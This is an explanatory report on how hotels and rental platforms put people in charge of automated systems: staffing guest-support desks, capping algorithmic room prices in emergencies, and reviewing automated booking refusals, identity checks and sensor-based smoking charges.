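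### How many people to have on duty

Call centres usually estimate staffing with the Erlang C formula. It starts from the load, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the average length of a call in hours. The load is the average number of people who would be busy.

Suppose a support desk receives 60 calls an hour, the software escalates 35% of them, and each escalated call takes a person eight minutes. Those 21 escalated calls create 21 × 8/60 = 2.8 hours of work every hour. Three people could barely keep up if calls arrived evenly, but they arrive at random, and a queue that forms in a busy ten minutes takes a long time to clear.

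With four staff, the terms for zero to three calls in the system add up to 1 + 2.8 + 2.8²/2 + 2.8³/6 = 11.38, and the term for all four being busy is (2.8⁴/24) × 4/(4 − 2.8) = 8.54. The chance that a guest has to wait is therefore 8.54/(11.38 + 8.54), or 43%. The chance that she waits longer than *t* minutes is 0.43 × e^(−(4 − 2.8) × *t*/8). For 15 minutes this is about 4.5%, so the desk answers about 95% of guests within that time.

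| Staff answering | Have to wait at all | Answered within 3 minutes | Answered within 15 minutes | Share of time busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 19% | 40% | 93% |
| 4 | 43% | 73% | 95% | 70% |
| 5 | 19% | 92% | 99.7% | 56% |
| 6 | 8% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 47% |

With three staff, guests wait 35 minutes on average, even though the staff have slightly more capacity than the work requires. Six staff are busy less than half the time, so a manager may be tempted to send two home, but that would cut the share of guests who reach someone within three minutes from 98% to 73%.

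A Spanish hotel that has to answer 95% of requests in under three minutes needs six people at this load, because five fall just short. California's 15-minute rule is harder to staff for, because the text that GovBuddy reproduces sets no percentage. With four staff, about one guest an hour would wait longer than 15 minutes. That may well satisfy the law, but nobody can yet be sure, so a chain should choose its own target and record its reasons.

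#### What the formula assumes

The Erlang C formula assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that their lengths follow a particular pattern (many short calls and a few very long ones), that anyone on duty can take any call, that calls are answered in order of arrival, and that nobody hangs up. In practice, the queue is shorter than the formula predicts, but only because some guests hang up.

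It also includes only the people answering calls. If breaks, training and paperwork take a fifth of each shift, keeping six people on the phones requires eight on the rota.

The result is very sensitive to both call volume and call length. If calls double to 120 an hour on a Friday evening and stay there, the load rises to 5.6, and six staff answer only about 29% of guests within three minutes. As the chatbot gets better at easy questions, the cases left for people get harder. If those cases take 12 minutes instead of eight, the load is 4.2 and four staff fall further behind every hour.

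### When all the locks fail at once

A lock system failure breaks the assumption that calls are independent. Suppose 40 guests come back from dinner, find that their keys don't work and all call at once. Six staff who spend eight minutes on each call reach 12 guests within 15 minutes, and the last four guests wait 48 minutes. The desk would need 20 people to reach everyone within 15 minutes. No hotel keeps 20 people for this, and it wouldn't help much, since an agent on the phone can't open a lock that has failed.

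Treating the 40 calls as one incident is better. If three guests in the same building report a lock problem within ten minutes, the software should alert the duty manager and send every guest there the same message, with a place to wait and the time of the next update. Staff with master keys can then go from door to door. At three minutes a door, one person takes two hours and three people take 40 minutes, so they should begin with guests who need medicine or have small children with them. Staff need keys that work without the lock system and a list of guests and rooms printed every evening.

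California's exception for computer outages may protect the chain from a penalty, but the guests still need their rooms.

### Who answers at night

| Night cover | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| On-site staff | Open a door, look at the heating, calm a frightened guest, meet an ambulance | Help several guests at once, or leave the desk and still answer the phone |
| Shared regional desk | See bookings and free rooms across the group, send new door codes, move guests to another hotel, pay refunds | Touch anything in the building |
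| Outsourced centre | Answer quickly in many languages and absorb ordinary busy periods | Act on the hotel's systems or spend its money, unless the contract allows it |

On-site cover is the most expensive option. Covering an eight-hour night all week takes 56 hours per person, so ten hotels with one receptionist each pay for 560 hours a week, while a regional desk with two people pays for 112. If each hotel escalates one eight-minute call every two hours, calls occupy an average of 0.67 people at the desk. By the Erlang C formula, two people should then answer about 90% of calls within three minutes. Desk staff also get more practice than a receptionist who sees one difficult case a week.

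Replacing on-site receptionists with a regional desk saves less than it seems to, because every building still needs someone who can get there. The hotel should pay keyholders to be on call and know how long each one takes to get there at 3 a.m. For an unstaffed building, a regional desk with a keyholder ten minutes away seems a reasonable minimum. In a large hotel, where someone is likely to be ill or locked out on most nights, an on-site receptionist is worth the money.

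An outsourced call centre is the easiest option to arrange and the most likely to repeat the policy. Sharing the software's screen with the centre solves only the information problem. National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* advises companies to review their service agreements with outsourced call centres before the law takes effect. Such agreements often reward speed. A hotel's agreement should also let agents pay at least €150, reassign a room and wake the duty manager. If they can't do any of that, the centre should take the message and pass the guest straight to the regional desk.

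## Overseeing automated room prices

Guests don't ask for a person to step in when a room price is wrong, as they would if they couldn't open their door. Most can't tell that the price is wrong, and those who can will book quickly if it is too low or go elsewhere if it is too high. A hotel therefore has to build oversight of prices into its revenue management system, and most of that oversight has to work before guests see the price.

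### How the system arrives at a price

The system starts from data about demand. EHL Hospitality Insights lists past occupancy, seasonality, cancellations, events and the pace of bookings among the main inputs. Revenue managers measure that pace as "pickup", the number of new reservations for a night over a given period. In an example from Hospitality Net's *Hotel Demand Management*, reservations for a Saturday rise from 30 to 45 over two weeks, a pickup of 15. Many systems also collect competitors' public prices.

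The software then forecasts how many guests would book at each price and picks the price that should earn the most. Suppose a 60-room hotel in California has 20 rooms left for Saturday:

| Price | Guests who would book | Rooms sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 | 24 | 20 | $3,200 |
| $180 | 19 | 19 | $3,420 |
| $200 | 16 | 16 | $3,200 |

The system chooses $180, even though this leaves one room empty. A real system repeats the calculation for every room type and arrival date, and has to allow for guests who stay several nights. Unless someone adds a limit, the calculation does not account for whether a price is legal or whether the hotel could justify it to a guest.

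Finally, the system either recommends the price to a manager or publishes it. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) describes price recommendations at nine European hotels. The manager logs in, sees the current and recommended prices side by side, and can accept a set of recommendations with one click. To set a different price, she has to open another screen and type it in. By contrast, GuestRev, which several Las Vegas hotels have used, has an "autopilot" setting that sends its prices straight to the hotel's booking records.

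### Where people can set limits

The table shows possible settings for the $180 room, and what each would do if the software suddenly calculated a price of $265.

| Control | Setting | Effect on $265 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Never below $120 | None |
| Ceiling | Never above $320 | None |
| Change limit | At most 15% a day without approval | Holds the price and alerts a manager |
| Approval | The old price stays until a manager accepts the new one | She can accept or reject it |
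| Suspension | Anyone on duty can stop automatic changes | Works only if someone notices |
| Override | A manager enters her own price with an end date | She can replace it with any other price |

Garcia and colleagues note that some pricing companies' software automatically publishes any price inside an agreed range and sends the rest to a person for approval. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, relies more on supervision. Its algorithms price most products while managers watch and can override the algorithms, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues.

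The range has to be wide enough for managers to keep up with the requests. The invented group of 100 hotels has 182,500 prices. If 1% of them leave the range in a day, managers receive 1,825 requests, which take about 15 hours at 30 seconds each. The system should group requests that have the same cause, so that a manager decides once about a concert in Seville instead of separately for every room type.

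Suspending the pricing software can leave a wrong price in place. If the software has just published $18 instead of $180 and the night manager presses "freeze", the hotel keeps selling rooms at $18. The button should restore the last prices that passed all the checks, then stop further changes.

An override can also outlast its reason. GuestRev lets a manager make an override persistent, which is useful if roadworks will keep guests away for three weeks. But if she sets the rate at $140 and forgets to remove the override, the hotel will still charge $140 after the road reopens, so the system should prompt her for an end date.

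Someone on each shift also needs permission to override prices. GuestRev lets users change a recommendation only if the hotel has given them that permission. If the only person who has it works weekdays from nine to five, nobody can correct a price on Saturday night.

### A $180 room after a wildfire

Suppose a wildfire forces people out of a nearby town at noon on Saturday. Forty-five travellers now want the 20 rooms at $180, and the software calculates that 20 of them would pay $265, which would earn the hotel $5,300 instead of $3,600. The software is working as intended, but in California the hotel could be breaking the law by charging that price.

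Section 396(d) of the California Penal Code, reproduced by FindLaw, bars hotels from raising their regular rates by more than 10% for 30 days after the President, the governor or a local authority declares an emergency. The limit is measured from the rates advertised immediately before the declaration. The $180 room can therefore cost at most $198, and the recommended $265 would be a 47% increase.

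The hotel may go higher only if it can prove that the increase comes directly from extra costs for goods or labour, from regularly scheduled seasonal rates, or from prices it had already agreed by contract. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17568.5* reproduces a parallel rule with the same limit and exceptions. If the hotel rents a generator for $1,500 a night, the extra cost is $25 for each of its 60 rooms, which gives it a good argument for charging $205. Higher demand isn't an exception, so the hotel can't defend a price above the limit by pointing to a higher demand forecast.

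#### Which price the 10% applies to

A hotel with automated pricing may have no single "regular rate". It might advertise the same room at $180 for Saturday, $150 for Tuesday and $240 for a holiday weekend. The most natural way to apply the cap is to save every advertised price at the time of the declaration and calculate a maximum for each room type and night.

The software may already have reacted to the fire by the time the governor declares an emergency. Suppose evacuees start booking at noon, the price reaches $265 at 2 p.m. and the declaration comes at 4 p.m. The hotel could argue that $265 was the rate it advertised immediately before the declaration. A prosecutor would reply that a two-hour-old price caused by the fire was never a "regular" rate. The hotel would be safer using the prices from before the fire, so it needs a price history it can search by the hour.

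A general change limit cannot replace this cap. Under the 15% limit in the table, the software could publish $207 without human approval, which is $9 above the cap. A 10% daily limit would allow $198 on the first day and $217.80 on the second. So the emergency cap has to be calculated from a fixed earlier price, however many times the software recalculates.

The emergency price limit also shouldn't expire automatically after 30 days. After the January 2025 fires, Los Angeles County's supervisors repeatedly extended the protection for hotel guests, which lasted from 7 January 2025 to 29 March 2026, nearly 15 months (Los Angeles County, 2026). Local rules can also be broader. One city code hosted by Code Publishing keeps the 10% limit for 60 days after the emergency and applies it to short-term rentals as well as hotels. A hotel group needs to store the rule for each place, with an end date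 that a person has to confirm.

#### Why the cap has to come before publication

If a manager checks prices only after the software has published them, guests can book at an illegal price before she corrects it. Suppose all 20 rooms sell at $265 in that time. The hotel has overcharged its guests by 20 × $67 = $1,340 and has to find and repay them. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Files Charges Against Los Angeles Real Estate Agent, Landlord* (2025) lists civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each booking counts as one violation, the hotel faces penalties of up to 20 × $2,500 = $50,000.

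Refunds also don't help a family that had $200 to spend on a room, saw a price of $265 and drove on. They never booked, so the hotel has no record of them.

The check should therefore be the last step before a price goes to the hotel's website and the booking platforms. If it comes earlier, for instance as a limit on what the software may recommend, a manager can still type in $230. With the check at the end, the system cuts both $265 and $230 to $198.

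Emergencies can happen outside office hours, so the software can monitor official announcements and apply the cap provisionally until an on-call manager confirms that it covers her hotel. If the alert was wrong, the hotel loses at most $1,340 on those 20 rooms. This is a routine task in California. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Consumer Alert on Price Gouging* (2026), for example, followed an emergency declaration in Calaveras County in August.

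### Enforcement since the Los Angeles fires

The Langham Huntington, a luxury hotel in Pasadena, seems to have made the mistake in the example. Prosecutors accused its owner of charging guests more than 10% above its regular rates after the Eaton fire. The parties agreed to a judgment in July 2026. It states that the company had an automated pricing system but that the cap "was not immediately implemented" (*Luxury hotel accused of price gouging during L.A. wildfire will pay*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

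Langham agreed to pay $300,000 in penalties and $20,000 in investigation costs. It must also refund guests, and Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Langham Hotels to pay $320K to settle Pasadena wildfire price-gouging lawsuit* puts those refunds at nearly $217,000 for January to April 2025 alone. The company admitted no liability, and there was no trial to establish how the delay came about. But the settlement requires the company to change its automated pricing so that prices don't rise unlawfully in a future emergency.

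By February 2025 the California Department of Justice had sent hotels and landlords more than 700 letters warning them about price gouging.

Companies that rent out homes have faced similar claims. Blueground, which rents furnished flats, must repay tenants and pay $1.2 million in civil penalties under a judgment announced in the Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto recovers full restitution*. The city has also sued Airbnb over more than 2,600 properties. Airbnb's position is harder to classify because hosts either choose their own prices or turn on its Smart Pricing tool, which adjusts prices to demand. Stempel reported in *Airbnb must face Los Angeles lawsuit alleging price gouging during 2025 wildfires* that a judge ruled the case can continue even if hosts set the prices, because the city alleges that Airbnb broke the law by advertising those prices and charging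 for the rentals. Airbnb disputes the allegations, and the ruling doesn't decide whether they are true. A platform could avoid the question of who set the price by applying the cap to every listing.

### The same room for $18

A price can also be far too low because a manager left out a zero or a file reached a booking site with the decimal point in the wrong place. Software can also set a wrong price without any typing mistake. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention automatic pricing failures that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01. The £0.01 prices cost many small sellers up to £100,000.

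If a $180 room is listed at $18, guests are probably the first to notice. Twenty bookings at that price cost the hotel $3,240 (20 × $162). The $120 floor would prevent this if the hotel applied it to typed prices as well as calculated ones. An alert on pickup, the rate of new bookings, is a useful second check. If a Saturday that normally sells two rooms an hour sells ten in ten minutes, the software should stop selling and call someone.

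The software may also wrongly treat the rush of bookings as strong demand and raise the price of the remaining rooms, or forecast a similar rush on the same date next year. Staff should mark these bookings as errors so that the software leaves them out of its forecasts.

Whether the hotel may cancel a booking made at a mistaken price depends on its contract terms and local law. Courts are generally more willing to release a seller when the buyer knew, or should have known, that the price was a mistake. California's Supreme Court went further in *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), releasing a car dealer from a sale even though the buyer had acted in good faith. A newspaper had advertised a Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995, and the court considered it too unfair to hold the dealer to the error.

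A hotel has a fairly strong case for cancelling an $18 booking of a $180 room, especially if one person booked 15 of them. Its case is much weaker at $150, which looks like an ordinary discount. Booking conditions that allow cancellation for "obvious errors" help in the $18 case, but consumer law may prevent a hotel from using them to cancel whenever it regrets a price.

As with a chatbot's mistaken promise, it matters whether the guest has already acted on the price. If the hotel writes to everyone within the hour and offers free cancellation or a room at $150, most will have lost very little. Honouring the price for four guests who have already bought flights or reached the desk would cost $648 for one night. That is a smaller loss to the hotel than a dispute in the lobby, and it is probably fairer.

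### How hotel managers respond to recommendations

Limits catch extreme prices, but most overrides concern ordinary ones, such as when a manager prefers $195 to the recommended $180. Garcia and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on these decisions in hotels. They obtained almost six million daily observations of prices and recommendations, along with about 60,000 bookings, from nine hotels over roughly 14 months. The hotels were family businesses with about 50 rooms each, and eight were in resorts.

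The software changed its recommendation for a given room and date about once a week, but managers changed the price only about once every 35 days. When they did, they used the exact recommended price 84% of the time, rising to 95% if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%.

These percentages cover only cases where the hotel's existing price had matched an earlier recommendation, about a third of all observations. They leave out managers who had already set a different price. Across the full data, managers copied the recommendation less often, in about two-thirds of their price changes.

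The 95% figure is the most worrying one for oversight. A manager should examine a recommended 47% increase after a wildfire, yet managers were more likely to copy a recommendation the more it had changed. Large changes may often have been right, and the data don't show how long anyone thought about them. But a hotel shouldn't rely on one-click approval to enforce a legal cap.

Managers who typed in their own prices changed them by less than the software recommended. For every 1% change in the recommendation, they changed the price by 0.72% on average. If the software recommended raising a $180 price by 10% to $198, a manager would typically raise it to about $193.

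#### Why the software might exaggerate

Garcia and colleagues attribute this pattern to the manager's limited time. She can ignore the price with no effort, copy the recommendation with a little attention, or work out her own price with much more. A small recommended change isn't worth her time. The software company earns a fixed fee, but it advertises how much its clients' revenue has grown, so it wants her to act more often. It can encourage this by recommending larger changes than its data justify, but a manager who suspects this will discount them.

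The researchers estimate that the software exaggerated the price changes it recommended by a factor of about 1.2, so if its data justified a rise of 10%, it recommended about 12%. They had no access to the algorithm, so they inferred this from how prices and recommendations moved together. Managers might also make smaller changes because they fear annoying regular guests, although the researchers think the time and attention required explain most of this behaviour. A hotel can ask its supplier whether the software adjusts its recommendations to get managers to respond.

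#### What full automation might gain

The researchers then used their model to estimate what would happen if the software set every price itself. Compared with a hotel that never changed its prices, the existing arrangement, in which managers decide, reduced losses from wrong prices by only about 1% to 2%, after counting the managers' time. Full automation would reduce them by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain would come from changing prices more often.

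In the model, the best price for a night depends partly on information the software has and partly on information the manager could find out. The software's share ranged from 4% to 36% across the nine hotels. Managers could therefore have supplied most of the relevant information at every hotel, but they rarely had time to use it. At the hotel where the software's share was 4%, automation would achieve almost none of the possible improvement.

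No hotel in the study switched to automation, so these gains are estimates from a model. The managers also regularly told the software company about local demand, and they might stop if they no longer looked at prices. The model leaves out emergencies and typing errors, either of which can lose more money in one night than slightly better prices earn in months. Garcia and colleagues published the study in *Management Science* in January 2026, but the bookings are several years older. Within those limits, the study supports letting software make small, frequent changes inside a range while managers spend their time on nights they know something about.

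### Overriding the forecast instead of the price

Managers can also correct the occupancy forecast before the software uses it to calculate the price. For example, if the hotel has agreed to house 30 wedding guests who haven't booked yet, a manager can raise the forecast.

*Judgmental Adjustments of Algorithmic Hotel Occupancy Forecasts* (Koupriouchina, van der Rest and Schwartz, 2023) examines whether the frequency of users' overrides affected accuracy in 20,081,973 forecasts across seven time horizons, meaning how far ahead the forecast looked. It uses a multilevel regression, which accounts for the similarity between repeated forecasts from the same source. A hotel may forecast the same Saturday many times, so 20 million forecasts don't amount to 20 million independent tests of human judgment.

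In her dissertation, Koupriouchina found that the effect of managers' adjustments to forecasts differed from hotel to hotel, so a manager can't assume that a result from another hotel applies to hers. Koupriouchina also found that forecasts became considerably more accurate as the date being forecast approached. A manager therefore can't judge her own skill by comparing an adjustment she made a week ahead with a system forecast from three months ahead, since the later forecast would probably be better whoever made it.

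A hotel can fairly easily check whether a manager's changes improve the system's occupancy forecasts by saving both forecasts for the same night at the same time. Suppose the system forecasts 40 occupied rooms, the manager changes this to 52, and guests occupy 49. The system was wrong by nine rooms and the manager by three. After a hundred such nights, the hotel will have a reasonable idea of whether her changes help. Price overrides are much harder to judge. If she charges $195 instead of $180 and sells 17 rooms, nobody knows how many she would have sold at $180.

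In three studies, Schwartz, Webb and colleagues (2021, *Enhancing the accuracy of revenue management system forecasts*) examined combining the two forecasts instead of choosing one. A simple average of 40 and 52 would be 46, also three rooms off in this example. Averaging works best when the person and the software tend to make different mistakes. If the manager mostly copies the system, averaging changes the forecast very little.

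#### Two experiments in spare parts

Experiments in another trade show cause and effect more clearly, because researchers can control who has the power to intervene. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer that let its merchants override a data-driven tool. The merchants might have information the tool lacked, just as a hotel manager might know about the wedding. The study measured profit, which is more useful to a business than accuracy because the size of a forecasting error doesn't always match the money it loses.

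*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a later, large experiment at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm before it calculated the rest. Their adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the software alone. This is good evidence that people can improve the results of automation, at least in that business.

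A hotel shouldn't expect the same 4.92%, because an unsold brake disc can be sold later and an unsold room night can't. Hotel prices also change faster than stock levels, and competitors can see them immediately. The division of work is most likely to carry over, with people supplying missing facts and software doing the calculation.

### When local knowledge helps

A manager's change to an automated price is most likely to help when she has important information that the system lacks, for example that a festival has moved to another weekend or that the hotel will close its pool for repairs. *Judgmental adjustments*, a section of the OTexts forecasting textbook, recommends adjusting a forecast only in such cases. According to the section, large adjustments tend to be the most accurate, while small ones often make a forecast worse, particularly small increases that reflect optimism.

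A plausible reason for the difference is that a person who changes a forecast from 40 rooms to 60 usually knows a specific fact, while one who changes it from 40 to 42 may only feel that Saturday looks promising. The software has probably already counted whatever gave her that feeling. For example, if she raises the forecast because rooms are selling quickly, she counts those recent bookings twice.

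OTexts also recommends making people document and justify their changes, because this discourages unnecessary ones. One line is enough if it gives a reason someone can check later, unlike "feels low". With a note such as "30 wedding guests, contract signed, not yet in the system", someone can check whether the guests came.

As with other reviews, the screen should ask the reviewer for a reason whether she accepts or rejects a large price change. For a small change, it could show the likely gain. If moving from $180 to $183 would bring in about $50 over the weekend but take ten minutes across three screens, her time may be better spent on other work.

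Workload also affects the result. Garcia and colleagues cite research at a fashion retailer in which the number of prices managers had to set strongly influenced how closely they followed the software. If a hotel asks one person to review 500 prices in a morning, that person will mostly accept the software's prices.

### Gibson v. Cendyn

A manager's freedom to reject a price can matter in competition law even if she seldom uses it. Guests who had rented rooms on the Las Vegas Strip sued Cendyn, the company behind GuestRev, and several hotel operators, including Caesars and Wynn. They claimed the shared software had raised room prices in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the case (*Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, reproduced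 by FindLaw).

On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other to follow the software. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, had restrained competition. The court disagreed because buying advice from the same company doesn't remove a hotel's incentive to undercut its rivals, and the licences didn't stop any hotel from using its own judgment to set prices.

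Hotels' freedom to reject recommendations supported the second reason. According to the guests, Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted GuestRev's prices 90% of the time. The court looked at what the contract let a hotel do, and answered that a hotel might often follow the software because it trusts it or finds it convenient, but that this doesn't turn the licence into a restraint.

The ruling does not protect every hotel that uses the same software. The court said that competitors can still break the law by agreeing among themselves to follow non-binding recommendations. It discussed an earlier case in which car dealers broke the law by agreeing to use a common price list as a starting point, although no dealer had to charge the listed price. It also noted that the guests hadn't accused Cendyn of sharing one hotel's confidential data with another, and that its analysis might change if a supplier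 did this.

The court expressly left open whether a firm restrains trade if it gives a third party binding power over its prices. Autopilot probably isn't binding in that sense if the hotel can switch it off and change any price. A contract that required the hotel to publish whatever the software calculated would be much closer to binding.

#### Since the ruling

The federal competition agencies have taken a stricter view. They argue that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm for starting prices, even if their final prices differ, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust implications of algorithmic pricing* (2025). The American Antitrust Institute objected in *AAI asks en banc Ninth Circuit to reconsider panel's algorithmic collusion opinion* that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny despite expert agreement that it can raise prices. The Supreme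 Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). That leaves the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force in the western states but doesn't mean the Supreme Court agrees with it.

Legislatures have also acted, and Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* predicts that new state and local laws will keep changing the rules. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement. It also prohibits coercing another business into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. Making "accept" the default button is probably not coercion by itself. A supplier would run a much greater legal risk if it charged hotels more for rejecting its prices or threatened to end their contracts.

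A hotel can let software publish ordinary prices automatically and still set its prices independently. It should choose its own floors, ceilings and change limits, and be able to switch off automatic publication without the supplier's permission. The contract should forbid the supplier from using the hotel's confidential data in recommendations for competitors. The hotel should also record which prices it rejects and why. If it accepts 97% of recommendations, its reasons for rejecting the other 3% will be some of its best evidence that it made its own decisions.

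## Reviewing refused bookings, account bans and charges after the stay

A wrong refusal, ban or smoking charge is harder to notice than a wrong room price, which affects everyone who looks at the room and which a manager can often find in the hotel's figures. These mistakes affect one guest at a time, and the company may never learn of them unless the guest complains. To complain effectively, the guest has to know what the software detected and find someone willing to consider another explanation.

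### A booking refused as a party risk

Airbnb bans disruptive parties and uses software to stop bookings that might lead to one. Airbnb's help page says the system uses signals from the reservation, the guest's account history, the listing and the topics of the guest's messages. The system may reject the booking and direct the guest to other places to stay, prompt the guest to acknowledge the party rules, or send the booking to an agent. Airbnb may also remove the guest's account. Guests who disagree can contact the company, but the page gives no deadline for a reply. The April 2024 version of the page also listed letting the host decide whether to accept a flagged booking, but the August 2026 version doesn't mention this.

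*Supplemental Letter*, part of the privacy group EPIC's complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, quotes Airbnb as naming some of the factors, including the guest's reviews, the age of her account, the length of the trip, the distance to the listing and whether the stay falls on a weekend. EPIC argued that the system risked unlawful discrimination.

Many people who aren't planning a party match all of these signals. Suppose a woman books a four-bedroom house 15 miles from her home for one Saturday night because eight relatives are coming to a funeral. She has no reviews because she opened her account to make this booking. The software can't distinguish her booking from one for a party.

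Unverified posts on Airbnb's community forum describe similar refusals. In *Unauthorized Party Risk*, Vanessa2821 wrote that she had seven years of good history and a host who wanted to accept her. Airbnb answered each appeal by saying it was "upholding our decision", without giving a reason, so she booked through another company. In *Airbnb flagging all my bookings as Party Risk*, a host wrote that the system blocked one member of a group attending a work convention. Another member then booked the same house, and they were excellent guests. A group planning a party could have used the same workaround.

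### Why most flagged guests are innocent

Suppose 100,000 people try to book and 1 in 1,000 of them would cause serious trouble. The software catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would cause trouble | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,088 flagged guests, 1,998 (about 96%) are innocent. The software judges 98% of all bookings correctly, but there are so many innocent guests that the 2% it wrongly flags far outnumber the few guests who would cause trouble.

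A reviewer who knows that the software "catches 90%" may therefore think a flagged guest is probably guilty, when the chance is about 4%. She also can't clear anyone by looking again at the signals that led to the flag. If the software flags new accounts, most of the guests she reviews will have new accounts, whether or not they are guilty. She needs information that the software didn't use, such as the reason for the trip or the host's impression after talking to the guest.

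Refusing every flagged booking might still make sense. It would prevent 90 bad bookings but turn away 1,998 innocent guests, so it is worthwhile if a bad booking does more than about 22 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That could easily be true of parties where someone gets hurt, but it is less likely for noise complaints.

Human review prevents many wrong refusals but not all of them. If a reviewer clears 95% of the innocent guests and refuses 80% of those who would have caused trouble, she refuses about 100 innocent guests and 72 others. Wrong refusals fall by 95%, but 58% of the people she refuses are still innocent. Those guests need an appeal even though a person has already looked at their cases.

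The reviewer also gets one-sided feedback. She will hear about it if she accepts a booking and the guest throws a party, but not if she wrongly refuses a family on its way to a funeral. Over time this is likely to make her refuse more often. The software has a similar problem, because a refused booking produces no stay to learn from.

#### What Airbnb's figures show

Airbnb's *Our anti-party system returns for July 4 weekend* (2026) reports that the system redirected more than 20,000 people in the United States from booking entire homes over the July 4 weekend in 2025. It doesn't report how many of them were planning a party. It also reports that, of the US stays that went ahead in 2025, fewer than about 0.06% led to a report of a party.

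That rate can't simply replace the 1 in 1,000 in the example, because the software had already turned away the bookings it considered riskiest. But even if the redirected people were 100 times as likely as other guests to cause a report, only 6% of them, or about 1,200 of the 20,000, would have caused one. Some parties go unreported, so the number of parties could be higher, but it seems very likely that most of the people Airbnb redirected were innocent.

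Airbnb's redirection is milder than a ban because guests can still book private rooms and hotels, but these options don't suit a group, such as eight relatives, that wants to stay together.

The number of people redirected has fallen. Airbnb's *Cracking down on summer holiday parties with anti-party technology* reports about 51,000 in the US over the Memorial Day and July 4 weekends of 2024. For 2025, Airbnb's *Rolling out our anti-party system for Memorial Day weekend* reports nearly 11,000 for Memorial Day weekend, which makes about 31,000 for both holidays. The fall could be due to a better system, a less strict one, or fewer people trying to book.

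### A guest locked out by a failed check

The software compares a guest's face with her passport photograph and scores their similarity. The check fails if the score is below a set level or if the name on the passport differs from the one on her account.

An honest guest can fail an identity check because her passport photo is nine years old, she submitted a picture taken in a dark taxi, or she booked under her married name. The hotel's records should distinguish "could not confirm" from "found signs of fraud", since a later reviewer may treat any failed check as evidence against her.

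A guest who tries to fix a failed payment can set off a fraud check. Suppose her bank declines a foreign purchase, so she tries the card again and then uses her husband's. The software records two failed payments and a card in another name, a pattern that might also come from someone testing stolen cards. It suspends her account, and she loses access to the booking she already had for that night.

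In these cases the reviewer should use a different method from the software, because running the same photographs through the same comparison will probably give the same answer. The reviewer can look at the guest and her passport over live video, where the law allows it, or accept a second document that shows her former name. If a card is declined, the guest can ask her bank to release the payment, or she can pay another way.

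Clearing the guest may not restore what she lost. In *Reservation Cancelled by Airbnb Due to Account Review*, a post on the same forum, the host Karisan wrote that Airbnb had cancelled a confirmed booking and that the price had since risen. Such a guest needs both her account and her original price back. If the home has gone to someone else, she needs help finding another at a similar price.

Account bans are harder to challenge when the guest doesn't know the reason. Elliott Advocacy's *Help! I’m locked out of my Airbnb account after I spilled food* lists possible grounds including a conviction for a violent crime, an address in Russia, a party and damage to a home. Someone with the same name as a convicted criminal would have to prove who she is, while someone whose host reported a party would need evidence about the stay. In another case, Elliott Advocacy described a banned guest who could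 only wonder whether his new passport was involved. The columnist thought it wasn't, called Airbnb's process a black box and suspected that it was largely automated.

### A smoking charge based on a sensor

Some hotels put air sensors in rooms to detect smoke and vapour. When the readings match a pattern that the vendor associates with smoking, the system alerts the front desk and produces a report. The hotel then adds a fee to the guest's bill or charges her card after she leaves.

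Couch-Friedman (2026), a consumer columnist at the travel site The Points Guy, describes four disputes from 2025 over sensors made by a company called Rest. All the guests said they were nonsmokers, and all got their money back after she contacted the hotel or its managers.

| Guest and hotel | Fee | What the guest offered | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikel and Christe Wilham, The Strat, Las Vegas | $396 | Asked for an immediate inspection; he had just finished chemotherapy | Executives saw the complaint after the general manager had rejected it |
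| Joseph Tincher, Kimpton Palladian, Seattle | $500 | A nicotine test and a doctor's statement | A new general manager found no record of an inspection |
| Justin Hasty, Home2 Suites, Philadelphia | $300 | Time-stamped photos of the couple at a convention during the alert | The company that manages the hotel reviewed the case |
| Patrick Brown, The Strat | $566 | Medical records; his girlfriend had used hair spray, a blow dryer and a flat iron | The hotel considered the records and the lack of an inspection |

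Tincher's case shows how many reviews a guest can go through without anyone checking the facts. The hotel charged his card two days after he checked out. The first general manager refused the nicotine test and insisted the sensor didn't make mistakes. He later wrote that the hotel had checked the detection notes with the vendor, which confirmed they were valid. He offered to halve the fee, but Tincher refused. The card issuer then ruled for the hotel based on the sensor report and rejected appeals.

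Each of these reviews relied on the same sensor reading. The vendor confirmed its own data, and the card issuer saw the vendor's report. The new manager instead looked for other evidence that someone had smoked. He found none, so he reversed the charge without asking for the doctor's statement.

Rest told Couch-Friedman that it provides air quality data and doesn't charge guests, and that hotels should use discretion and consider the guest's circumstances. But its printed report contains the sentence "The data indicates that smoking occurred during this period" and rules out hair spray as a cause, so a receptionist who sees only the report has little reason to use discretion.

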